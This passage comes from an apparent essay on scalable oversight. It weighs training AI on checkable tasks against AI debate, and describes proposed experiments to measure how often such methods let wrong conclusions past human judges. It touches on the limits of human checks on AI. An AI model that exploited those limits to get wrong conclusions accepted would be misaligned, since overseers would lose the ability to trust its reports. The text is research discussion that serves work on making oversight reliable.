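They are also cautious about the two main ways to make the plan work. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to the rest. Some people expect it to as training covers more kinds of tasks, and point out that models already write well. But people can judge writing fairly reliably, so that success doesn't show that the skill will carry over to tasks people judge badly.

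The other way is to split a hard judgment into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate until a person only has to decide a single disputed point. This suits a deductive argument, because one false step can be enough to reject it. A safety estimate instead depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence whose errors may be correlated, and no existing method combines the separate judgments about them satisfactorily.

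Experiments could address some of this dispute. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, and testing whether a given method helps the non-experts reach the right verdict. They also propose using finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in a model's training data. Such tests could measure how often each method lets a wrong conclusion through. Applying that rate to questions no expert can answer would still require judging how similar the two kinds of question are.
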